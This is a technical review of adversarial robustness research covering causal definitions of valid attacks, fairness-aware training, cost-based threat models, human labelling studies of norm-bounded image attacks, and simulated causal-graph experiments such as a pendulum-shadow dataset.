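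Robust recourse may not exist for anyone, even if ordinary recourse exists for everyone. This happens when the region of approved applicants is too thin to hold a whole ball. In experiments on five datasets, shifts of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to invalidate ordinary recourse. The corrected advice withstood every attack tried on linear classifiers within the intended radius. For neural networks, some of it failed at radii of 0.1 and 0.5, because the search does not always find the worst shift.

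Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also trained classifiers to be closer to linear around each person and to rely more on features that people can change. This raised the share of people with robust recourse by up to 100%. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two datasets and did not fall on the other three. The training has a drawback for security, though, because applicants who cheat also gain more when a classifier gives more weight to features they can change.

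### Treating two values of an attribute as the same

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and their co-authors used the causal ball to define *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. They wanted a measure of similarity that ignores a protected attribute such as sex, so they compared each person with a *counterfactual twin*, the same person with the other value of the attribute and all its effects recomputed. Changing only the recorded sex would not be enough, because sex may have affected other features, such as hours worked.

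The distance between twins is zero by definition. The ball incorporates this by using a "semi-latent space", which keeps the actual value of the protected attribute and the noise of every other variable. The protected attribute needs separate treatment because it may have causes of its own. For example, if marital status is protected and depends on age, an intervention that sets marital status removes its dependence on age, and its old noise term no longer determines it.

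For a small enough radius, the permitted changes are then a union of balls, one around the person and one around each twin:

B(v) = ⋃ₛ B⁺(v̈ₛ)

Here v̈ₛ is the twin with value s, and B⁺ is the causal ball with the attribute held fixed. At radius zero, only the twins remain. The radius has to be small enough that other categories, such as country, don't change too.

Their linear synthetic dataset has a protected attribute S, which is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and two other features:

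X₁ := 2S + U₁
X₂ := S − X₁ + U₂

Someone with S = 0, X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0 has a twin with S = 1, X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −1. The Euclidean distance between the two points is 2.45, but both are in the ball even when its radius is 0.05.

To train against this ball, Ehyaei and colleagues put it in place of the norm ball in the min-max formula for adversarial training:

min_ψ E_(v,y) [ max_w∈B(v) ℓ(h_ψ(w), y) ]

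Here h is the classifier, ψ its parameters and ℓ the loss. The group also proposed CAPIFY, which replaces the search for the worst point w with a penalty. The penalty sums the loss on the worst twin, the slope of the loss around the person, and the largest departure of the loss from a straight line within the ball.

### Results on census, court and synthetic data

The experiments used Adult, the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, and several synthetic datasets, each with 100 random seeds. For the two real datasets, the causal graph came from earlier fairness research. The table gives the results for a radius of 0.05. The unfair area is the share of people whose ball contains a point that the classifier labels differently. The next column counts only differences between twins, and the last counts only differences with the protected attribute held fixed.

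| Data and training | Accuracy | Unfair area | Twins differ | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Adult, causal adversarial | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Adult, CAPIFY | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS, causal adversarial | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS, CAPIFY | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
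| Linear synthetic, ordinary | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Linear synthetic, causal adversarial | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Linear synthetic, CAPIFY | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On Adult, CAPIFY cut the unfair area by two thirds, while accuracy fell by two points. The whole reduction in unfair area came from treating twins alike. The share of people whose classification changed under a small causal shift did not fall on either real dataset, so these results are evidence of greater fairness but not of greater resistance to attack. On the linear synthetic data, that share fell by half.

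Direct training against the ball did not reduce the unfair area on Adult, and on the linear data it more than doubled it. Ordinary adversarial training did just as badly on the linear data, so the causal ball is probably not the reason. The CAPIFY paper attributes the poor accuracy to known problems with adversarial training, which its penalty is meant to avoid. It acknowledges that the penalty does not guarantee a fair classifier.

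In a later paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) instead let the adversary shift the whole data distribution, subject to a limit on the average causal distance. The adversary can therefore move a few people a long way and leave the rest unchanged. For linear equations and many common losses, the worst case has an exact formula, so the trainer doesn't have to search for it. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the unfair area from 0.26 to 0.05 on COMPAS and from 0.40 to 0.04 on the linear synthetic data, but lowered accuracy by two or three points.

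On Adult, it wasn't worth the loss of accuracy, which fell from 0.79 to 0.73 while the unfair area fell only from 0.05 to 0.04. There was little unfairness to remove because this paper used logistic regression, whereas the earlier one used a neural network. Even without protection, logistic regression had a smaller unfair area on Adult than the network trained with CAPIFY, and was slightly more accurate. The comparison is rough because the two papers' set-ups differ, but choosing a simpler classifier seems to have helped at least as much as the penalty.

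### The label does not always hold

The training formula gives every point in the ball the original person's label y. Ehyaei and colleagues build this assumption into their distance, which becomes infinite if the label changes. But the ball allows changes to the noise of every feature, including causes of Y, which the definition of a valid attack forbids changing. In Adult, where the label is a person's income bracket, the features that change include education and working hours.

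The linear synthetic dataset has a known equation for the label, in which the log-odds of Y = 1 are X₁ + X₂. All three features are then causes of Y, directly or through another feature, so the dataset has no valid attacks under the definition.

The assumption causes little error for small shifts. The equations give X₁ + X₂ = S + U₂, so moving the noise by 0.05 changes the log-odds by at most 0.05 and the probability of Y = 1 by little more than one percentage point. The assumption fails badly for twins, because changing S from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 1. For example, the person at (0, 0, 0) has a 50% chance of Y = 1, and their twin has a 73% chance.

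The most accurate classifier possible predicts 1 whenever X₁ + X₂ is positive, and is right about 70% of the time. It gives twins different predictions whenever U₂ is between −1 and 0, which is true of 34% of people. Most of the unfair area that ordinary training left on this dataset therefore reflects a real effect of S on the outcome. Setting the distance between twins to zero means deciding that S should not affect the decision despite this effect. That may be right for a court or a lender, but if changing an input also changes its correct answer, the result is not an adversarial example.

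A classifier can be fair here without losing much accuracy. The rule "answer 1 if X₁ + X₂ − S is above −0.5" depends only on U₂, so it always gives twins the same answer. It is right about 68% of the time, and its unfair area at a radius of 0.05 is about 4%. The distributional method came close, with 66% accuracy and an unfair area of 4%. CAPIFY lost more accuracy than necessary, with 62% accuracy and an unfair area of 19%.

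A defender concerned with attacks can keep the distance without the assumption by moving only the noise of manipulable causes. In the model with V₁ and V₂, with a limit of 1, the ellipse shrinks to the line segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1) if the adversary can set only V₂. If the adversary can set only V₁, the ellipse shrinks to the segment from (−1, −2) to (1, 2), because V₂ changes with V₁. These are valid attacks of limited size, provided that the variable the adversary sets is neither the target nor one of its ancestors.

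### When nobody knows the equations

Two models can have the same causal graph and produce the same observational and experimental data, yet give different distances. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei and colleagues) gives an example with three variables. When the first two are equal, the third equals its noise U₃ in one model and N − U₃ in the other. U₃ is spread evenly between 0 and N, so the third variable has the same distribution in both models. For a person observed at (1, 0, 0), setting the first variable to 0 gives (0, 0, 0) in one model and (0, 0, N) in the other. The person therefore has a different twin in each model, and no data can show which twin is right.

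Assuming additive noise rules out such cases, but the assumption may be false. The same paper suggests asking people which cases are similar and training a network to reproduce their judgements. In a test on Adult, a network trained on exact distances correctly classified whether two people were within 0.1 of each other about 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a network trained only on yes-or-no labels. The distances and labels came from a causal model the researchers had built, not from human judgements. The test therefore shows that a network can learn such a distance from good answers, but it does not show whether people would give such answers.

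The set of distributions considered can also be too large. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) limit the set to distributions that keep the structural equations and vary only the noise. This excludes distributions in which a negligible effect has become a large one. Earlier methods included them because they kept only the causal graph, which shows that one variable affects another but not how strongly.

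They choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution, and prove that the radius can shrink as the sample grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of variables. This guards well against the errors of a small sample, but a defender can't use it to predict how far an attacker will go, because an attacker's reach doesn't shrink when the defender collects more data.

### Limits set by the attacker's cost

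Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the norm with a budget. The adversary may turn an input x into any feasible input x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c is the cost of the change, for example in dollars. Their example is a fraud detector whose inputs include the amount of a transaction and the type of phone that sent it. A fraudster knows what another phone costs, whereas "imperceptible" has no sensible meaning for a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. Raising a value can also cost more than lowering it, which no norm allows.

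With a fixed budget, all attacks still count as equally attractive. Kireev and his co-authors therefore define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the adversary attacks only if the utility reaches some margin. Suppose that the fraudster needs a second phone for $500. Using it to get a $200 transaction through would lose $300, while a $2,000 transaction would bring in $1,500. A defence designed for attackers who spend at most $300 would not account for the second attack, even though it is profitable. In experiments on three datasets, the researchers found that defences with a single budget for every case can make a classifier less robust against adversaries who pursue profit.

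Costs are easier to justify than a radius in noise space because, like the list of manipulable causes, they are facts about the adversary. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, since a system that withstands an attack at one price also withstands it at a higher price.

However, a lower bound is easy to get wrong without a causal model. Adding up a separate price for every feature that changed overstates the cost when one change causes another. In the earlier credit-scoring example, a rise in income also lowers the debt-to-income ratio, so the applicant pays only for the rise in income. A defender who adds a price for the lower ratio will think the classifier safer than it is. The causal distance avoids this mistake by measuring only the interventions, but it isn't measured in money. To get a cost in money, a defender can put a price on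 each intervention and use the structural equations to work out its effects.

Kireev and colleagues argue that any feasible change within the budget that achieves the adversary's goal is a threat, even if it changes the true class. This is reasonable for fraud, because a stolen card is still stolen whichever phone the thief uses. It is wrong for a loan applicant who spends the budget on paying off debts and becomes able to repay the loan, so the rule against setting the causes of Y is still needed alongside a cost limit.

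A budget also doesn't always limit the size of a change. Turning a sheet of paper by 180° takes no more effort than turning it by 5°, so a defender who judges attacks by the effort they take has to prepare for both.

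## Studies with human labellers: do norm-bounded attacks keep the true class?

A norm limit, unlike a limit on the attacker's costs, is supposed to guarantee that the picture keeps its class. Researchers can check this by showing people the altered images. The results also help assess Zhang and colleagues' warning that FGSM and PGD may change the true class.

### Digits that change class inside the limit

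A standard attack changes the classifier's answer and is supposed to keep the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that do the reverse, altering the class people see but not the classifier's answer. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, they searched images of other digits, rotated and shifted these slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. They then changed the original towards it as far as the norm bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

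Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automatic changes and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, these figures rose to 37% and 88%. None of the unaltered digits received a new label.

Defences made classifiers worse at recognising these changes. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended network matched the human label on 33% of the digits that had changed class, while a network adversarially trained with the same limit matched it on none. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones.

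One of the classifiers was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers matched people's on 63% of the automatic images for that limit and 12% of the handmade ones. A classifier that always gave the original answer would get the same scores, since people had relabelled 37% and 88% of the images. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy treats the original answer as right for every image inside the limit.

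Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST digits are so uniform. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and changing a pure black or white pixel by 0.4 cannot move it across that threshold. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against an adversary who slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding noise. These networks agreed with people more often, although those trained with large noise limits still did worse than an undefended network. Rotation and shift are manipulable causes, so training on them seems to have discouraged the networks from relying on crude features that noise cannot disturb.

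Replacing the norm with a better measure of distance would not easily solve this problem. The same paper proves that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify images perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

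The limits in these experiments were very loose. A change of 0.4 can turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the contrast. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03. The researchers also searched for changes that altered an image's true class, so the experiments prove that such changes exist within the limit, but not that attacks aimed at a classifier's errors tend to produce them.

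### Photographs seen briefly, and attacks on robust networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested norm-bounded attacks on 38 people. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's blurring, and let each pixel change by up to 32/255 of its range. Viewers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

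Most viewers made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones, including 29 of the 35 who saw cats and dogs. Because the noise might have just made the pictures harder to see, the experiment also included images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, and these caused fewer mistakes than the attacked images. In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an airplane a cat or a dog, and they chose the attacker's target more than half the time.

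With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore concluded that the attack had not changed the true class and had fooled the viewers with limited time. They made their images by attacking networks that had no special protection apart from the added layer.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked 119 people online to sort pictures into nine kinds of animal after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 30, while two typical photographs in their collection are about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, a length of 30 comes to about 20/255 per value. People can still recognise the animal when random noise of this size is added.

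Changes of length 30 had little effect when computed from an ordinary network, but when they were computed from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes aimed at a particular animal led people to name it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same length limit, had no such effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

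This study also allowed large changes, but smaller ones had some effect. The share of answers naming the target class passed 10% when the change had an L2 norm of about 9. For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a norm of about 12. Disrupting people's answers took roughly twice as large a change as disrupting a comparable network's to the same degree.

These results support Zhang and colleagues' warning about gradient attacks, but only for some classifiers. An ordinary network relies on many patterns that people don't use, so an attacker can change its answer without altering anything people recognise. Adversarial training removes much of this reliance, so an attack on the trained network has to alter features that people use too, and is more likely to change the true class. A norm bound that preserves the true class in attacks on weak classifiers may therefore fail to do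 so when classifiers improve.

### The images that fooled the most robust CIFAR-10 model

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual limit of 8/255 on their best model, which classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and then the unaltered originals, marking their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, was a fourth labeller for the attacked versions.

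The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. They divided the invalid images into "deceptive" ones, where most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, and "ambiguous" ones, where no object was clear.

| Attacked test images | Number |
|---|---|
| Model correct | 7,371 |
| Model wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
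| Model wrong, image deceptive | about 280 |
| Model wrong, image ambiguous | about 440 |

The often-quoted estimate that 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from a different calculation. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would have been 90.46%, with about 10% wrong. By the stricter count in the table, 7.3% of the images were invalid, and under 3% clearly looked like something else.

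Some of the people's errors had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. The model gets about 630 of the 2,629 images wrong without any attack, and these are probably harder than average for people too. The attack therefore explains only about six of the nine and a half points by which people fell short of 100%.

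The attack also targeted the model, not people, so the 90% figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. The exact figure deserves little weight because the participants were three colleagues. The researchers acknowledged this and put some of the images into an online quiz so that others could add to the data.

#### The match with the scaling laws

The researchers compared the human result with a limit predicted from their own training runs. They fitted the loss L of an attacked model with N parameters and D training images to the formula

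L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. For training images of perfect quality, they estimated E = 0.48. They found that accuracy is roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496L, so setting L = 0.48 gives a limit of 89.8%, close to the 90.46% for people. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

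Invalid images would explain why the predicted limit is below 100%, since no classifier can reliably give a label that the image no longer supports. But the near-perfect match is partly luck. Another formula the researchers fitted to their runs gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a limit of 87%. All these limits are also far above the accuracy of any model they trained.

Invalid images explain little of the accuracy gap between the model and people. Without them, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, so the gap is still about 17 points.

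Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that researchers need new attack formulations that produce only images consistent with the original label. In the meantime, they suggested removing invalid images from the benchmark. A fixed list of exclusions would not work well, however, because the altered pixels depend on the model being attacked, and a photograph that becomes unreadable in an attack on one model might stay clear in an attack on another.

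Removing images also corrects only one of two kinds of scoring error. When an attack turns a horse into what people see as a dog, a model is marked wrong for answering "dog", which is arguably correct, and marked right for answering "horse", although people would disagree, as with the certified digit classifier. The study looked only at answers that were marked wrong, so it could not count errors of the second kind. The problem may start in training. In one example from the paper, a training attack turned a horse into something people could read as either a horse or a dog, and adversarial training teaches the model to call such an image a horse.

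### The record since 2024

As of April 2026, the 73.71% model still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the same model's AutoAttack score to 75.28% by adding a step that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. This blocks small variations that an attacker might exploit, but the step also has a slope of zero wherever it acts, which gives gradient attacks no information about which way to change the input. An adaptive attack that works around this reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks the model second.

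Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it before classification. By their account, their best model ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall, and used about 35% of the training computation of the leading defences. Random noise makes a defence look stronger when the attack doesn't average over the noise. One of their smaller models scored 67.24% on standard AutoAttack and 62.36% on a version that averages over the noise.

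At most 7.3 of the leading model's 26.3 points of error come from images that the labellers judged invalid. Most of the model's errors on this benchmark are therefore ordinary mistakes on images that people can still recognise.

Recent papers increasingly define adversarial attacks as changes that keep the true class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires an adversarial change to keep the label that an ideal labeller would give. Stalder and colleagues likewise exclude changes that mislead a human, which they call image counterfeiting. Their experiments nevertheless use AutoAttack, which scores every answer against the original label without a human check.

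There is still little human evidence at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on a 100-class classifier "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, but gives no rate. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a much larger survey, but its 330 participants, who each judged 50 images, were asked whether an image had been altered. People can notice that a photograph of a dog is grainy and still see a dog. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a procedure for large human studies of attacks without a norm limit, including checks that filter out inattentive participants. The same precautions would make studies of norm-bounded attacks more reliable than having three colleagues label images at home.

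### What labellers cannot tell from the picture

Bartoldson's group and Zhang's group mean different things by "valid". A labeller judges whether the picture still shows the class but cannot see which causes the adversary could set, so the labeller's answer does not depend on that. If the adversary uploads image files and can change every pixel, all the attacked images are valid in the causal sense, including the deceptive ones, because the animal in front of the camera was still a horse. If the adversary can only change the lighting in front of the camera, none of the pixel patterns that AutoAttack computes is valid, even where every labeller still sees a horse.

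The two tests can therefore disagree. People reject some valid attacks, such as an upside-down 6 that they read as a 9, and they accept harmless-looking changes that the adversary cannot make.

Because viewers with more time gave the right answer, Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled hurried viewers. They wrote that researchers would need a better source of truth than human labels to show that an attack had fooled people with unlimited time. A record of what caused the picture would provide one, although a heavily altered photograph may no longer correspond to any real scene.

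Which test to use depends on the purpose. Human labels suit a benchmark that compares classifiers with people on what a picture shows, but they are a poor guide for a bank that processes cheques. Suppose a customer writes a 4 on a cheque and a forger adds a stroke to make it a 9. Every labeller would read a 9, so a study like these would count its class as changed and discard the image. The customer still meant 4, and the bank needs to catch the forgery, perhaps by comparing the digit with the amount written in words.

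## Experiments in which the causal graph is known

A picture does not record what caused it, but researchers who simulate data write the structural equations themselves. They therefore know the true class of every example and can tell whether an attack changed it without asking people to judge. Zhang and colleagues used simulated measurements because they knew of no real dataset with a known causal graph. Cai and colleagues tested their propositions on a simulated regression and on computer-drawn pictures of a pendulum. The two groups seem at first to disagree about whether an attack through a co-parent does harm.

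### Five classes and twenty measurements

Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 examples and used 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. The target Y has five classes. It has one parent, which is a vector of five numbers, as well as ten children and five co-parents. The parent and the co-parents come from normal distributions. Each number a in the parent gets the score 0.2a² − 0.8a, and Y is the position of the highest score, with some noise. Each child is a quadratic function of Y and the co-parents, with random coefficients, plus its own noise.

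Deep CAMA, the generative classifier with separate networks for M and Z, received the true graph. The baseline was an ordinary network that took all twenty numbers as one list and passed them through hidden layers of 64, 16 and 32 units.

In one test, the researchers shifted the co-parents and let the children change in response. The ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply as the shift grew, while deep CAMA's changed little. In another, they shifted the children directly. Deep CAMA again did better, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unlabelled shifted data improved it further without lowering its accuracy on clean data. Downward shifts gave similar results.

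They also ran gradient attacks that could change only the children and co-parents, as the definition of a valid attack requires. Deep CAMA was again more robust, and fine-tuning helped. An attacker who can set all fifteen of these values can produce any combination of them, so every attacked input was reachable. However, the researchers describe no adaptive attack that anticipates the fine-tuning, and such an attack might reduce its benefit.

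None of these tests includes a classifier that uses only the parent, which would be a useful baseline because no valid attack can change its answers. It might also be accurate, because for typical values of a, the score falls as a rises, so Y is in effect the position of the smallest of the five numbers, apart from the noise. Whether this classifier would beat deep CAMA depends on the amount of noise, which the paper does not give.

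The researchers told the NeurIPS reviewers that the rival generative models they had added for images accept only one kind of input, so the ordinary network remained the only comparison on the measurement data. The meta-review of the paper by Zhang and colleagues also asked for comparisons with other published defences. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of deep CAMA's lead comes from the causal graph. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that the generative classifiers it tested, which had no causal graph, consistently did better than discriminative ones on standard tests of distribution shift.

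### Entering the wrong graph

Zhang and colleagues gave deep CAMA wrong causal graphs in two sets of runs, which provide the best evidence that the graph matters. In the first set, they entered one or more children as co-parents. Accuracy under attack fell, but deep CAMA still did better than the ordinary network as long as the errors were not too severe. In the second set, they swapped children with co-parents. The model remained competitive with the version given the correct graph when they swapped one pair, but became much less robust when they swapped more.

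The lung cancer graph from the background section suggests why a single mistake does little damage. Suppose someone enters fatigue, an effect of cancer, as a cause of coughing. In the training data, fatigue adds no information about coughing once cancer and allergies are known, so a well-trained model learns to ignore it when predicting coughing. The incorrect graph also has no direct link between cancer and fatigue, so the model can't use fatigue as evidence of cancer, but it can still use coughing. In the simulation, a model with one misplaced child can still use the other nine.

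A swap also places allergy among the effects of cancer. The model then cannot directly use an allergy as an alternative explanation for a cough, and has to carry that information through its hidden variable Z. The same problem arises for every child that depends on the misplaced co-parent, which may be why several swaps do much more harm than one.

A defender with real data would want to know whether the causal graph is wrong before an attacker finds out. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked whether such an error could be detected after training. Zhang and colleagues recommended working closely with domain experts and choosing a suitable causal discovery algorithm, but they offered no test for a trained model.

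### A regression with eight variables

Cai and colleagues built a larger version of their linear model. Its noise terms u all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to predict y from the other seven variables.

```
A  := u_A
P1 := A + u_P1
P2 := A + u_P2
y  := P1 + P2 + u_y
CP := u_CP
C1 := CP + 4y + u_C1
C2 := C1 + y + u_C2
D  := C1 + C2 + u_D
```

P1 and P2 are the parents of y, C1 and C2 its children, and CP a co-parent. The weights of the best linear predictor follow from the equations. The parents, the difference C1 − CP and the difference C2 − C1 each give a noisy measurement of y, and weighting them by their precision gives

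ŷ = (P1 + P2 + 3·C1 + C2 − 4·CP) / 18

A and D are outside the Markov blanket and have zero weight. The table shows how much ŷ changes when an attacker adds 1 to a variable, first with the other inputs held fixed and then with all its effects on them included.

| Variable raised by 1 | Other inputs fixed | Consequences computed |
|---|---|---|
| Co-parent CP | −0.22 | 0 |
| First child C1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
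| Second child C2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Raising CP also raises C1 and C2 by 1 each, and the three contributions cancel. Raising C1 also raises C2, which makes the attack a third stronger than one that adds the same amount to C1 but leaves C2 unchanged.

Cai and colleagues trained a linear model and a small neural network with 32 hidden units, along with adversarially trained versions of both. They let an attacker change the chosen variables by 5% to 50% of their range. Setting the co-parent had no effect on any of the models, even when the attacker could use their gradients. Setting C1 caused large errors, and setting both children caused only slightly larger ones. In the calculation, moving C1 by one standard deviation shifts the prediction by 2.4, and moving both children by one standard deviation each shifts it by 2.5. The typical error on clean data is 0.24.

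Attacks with computed consequences also did more damage than noise added to the same variables, as the table predicts for C1. The same was true for the pair C1 and C2, which the formula doesn't predict. When an attacker sets both children, only D changes as a consequence, and D has no weight in the best predictor. The trained models presumably relied somewhat on D, since it is almost a copy of C1 + C2.

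Adversarial training with changes of at most 0.1 did not remove the weakness to C1. A predictor that used only the parents would have an average squared error of 1 under all these attacks, compared with 1/18 for ŷ on clean data. The attacker has to move C1 by about 4.4, or two fifths of a standard deviation, before this predictor does better than ŷ. That is a small change by the standards of the experiment, so a defender facing a capable attacker here would be right to stop using the children.

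### Why the ordinary network failed when co-parents shifted

Setting a co-parent had no effect in this regression, as Proposition 2 predicts, but the same kind of change severely degraded the ordinary network's performance in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The correct rule did not change with the shift, so the network must have learned it badly, at least for the test inputs.

The network had only 450 examples to learn from, or about 90 for each of the five classes if they were equally common, and roughly 3,100 adjustable weights. It used ReLU units, so it had to approximate each quadratic relation with straight pieces. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest case by fitting x² with networks of twelve hidden units. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends the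 networks used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly helped the networks place their bends better. In the experiment with twenty inputs, the network had to place its bends in many more dimensions with only three times as many points.

The shift then moved the inputs out of the region that the training data covered. If the five co-parents each have variance 1 and shift by 2, a typical shifted example lies about 5 units from the centre of the training data, while the most extreme of 450 training examples lies about 4.3 units away. The children also move, because they depend on the co-parents.

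Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become almost exactly linear just outside the training range. They proved this for wide two-layer networks and observed it for other depths and widths. These networks can extrapolate a linear relation correctly if the training data cover every direction, but they fail to extrapolate quadratic ones.

An invented example shows how this defeats a classifier. Let X = Y + C², where Y is 0 or 1 and C lies between −2 and 2 in the training data. The right rule is to subtract C² from X, whatever the value of C. Suppose a network has learned this rule perfectly inside the training range, but above C = 2 it extends C² as a straight line with slope 4. When an adversary sets C to 3, the network subtracts 8 instead of 9 and is left with Y + 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it outputs 1 every time, and its accuracy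 falls to 50%.

This also explains why the regression by Cai and colleagues gave the opposite result. The correction for the co-parent in that regression is linear (−4·CP/18), so a network that extrapolates it linearly is correct at any distance from the training data. Proposition 2 holds in both experiments, but a trained network could be expected to follow it outside its training data only in the linear one.

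Where a network has no training data, its predictions may even depend on how training happened to start. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations (2024)*, small ReLU networks that all predicted well at the inputs 0 and 1 made different predictions for inputs in between, where they had no training data.

Deep CAMA's robustness is harder to explain. Its networks also use ReLU units, and it was trained on the same 450 examples. In the invented example, a generative classifier built from such a network makes the same mistake. At C = 3 it predicts X = 8 for class 0 and X = 9 for class 1. A true 0 produces X = 9, so the classifier labels it 1. The guarantee for a perfectly learned p(x|y,c) doesn't help at values of c that were absent from the training data.

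The difference has several possible explanations. Deep CAMA compares predictions for ten children, and errors in those predictions may partly cancel when they don't resemble the difference between any two classes. Its hidden variable Z may absorb an error that affects all the classes equally. Its layers, most of which have 500 units, are also much wider than those of the ordinary network. The published tests can't separate these effects.

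Training both classifiers on many more examples, with co-parents spread over the whole range of the later shifts, would help to settle the matter. If poor coverage caused the ordinary network's collapse, the network should recover. If it still collapsed, the result would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation that discriminative networks fail to use the stable mechanism. A designer who already knows the form of the mechanism could also build that form into the network. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic relation well, although a four-layer one did not. This approach requires knowing more than the causal graph, which shows only which variables affect which.

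### Pictures of a pendulum

The third experiment uses a simple scene: a lamp shines on a pendulum, which casts a shadow on the ground. The target is the pendulum's angle y, between 0° and 45°. The light's angle ℓ, between 45° and 90°, is independent of y. Together they determine the shadow by the rules of projection. Simplifying the equations that Cai and colleagues give for the scene, the length of the shadow is

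9.5 × (sin y + cos y / tan ℓ)

The position of the shadow's midpoint also depends on both angles. The shadow's length and position are therefore children of the target, and the light is a co-parent of the target.

Cai and colleagues divided the pendulum's angle into 50 classes, each about 0.9° wide, and trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, to predict the class. They also made adversarially trained versions with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. No human labeller could sort pendulums this finely by eye, but the simulator records the true angle.

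The attacks on pictures use a learned generative model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder estimates the causes of the picture. The attacker then changes one or more of them by up to 30% of their range, guided by the gradients of a classifier, and recomputes the consequences. The decoder then draws the new picture. The experiments also tested random changes made without gradients. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. All the gradient attacks used gradients from ResNet-50, so their success on the other networks shows how well they transfer.

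| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | VGG-16 | VGG-16, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light angle, gradients | 75.3 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Shadow length, gradients | 98.6 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Shadow position, gradients | 95.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 92.6 |
| All three, gradients | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Light angle, random | 57.7 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 58.9 |
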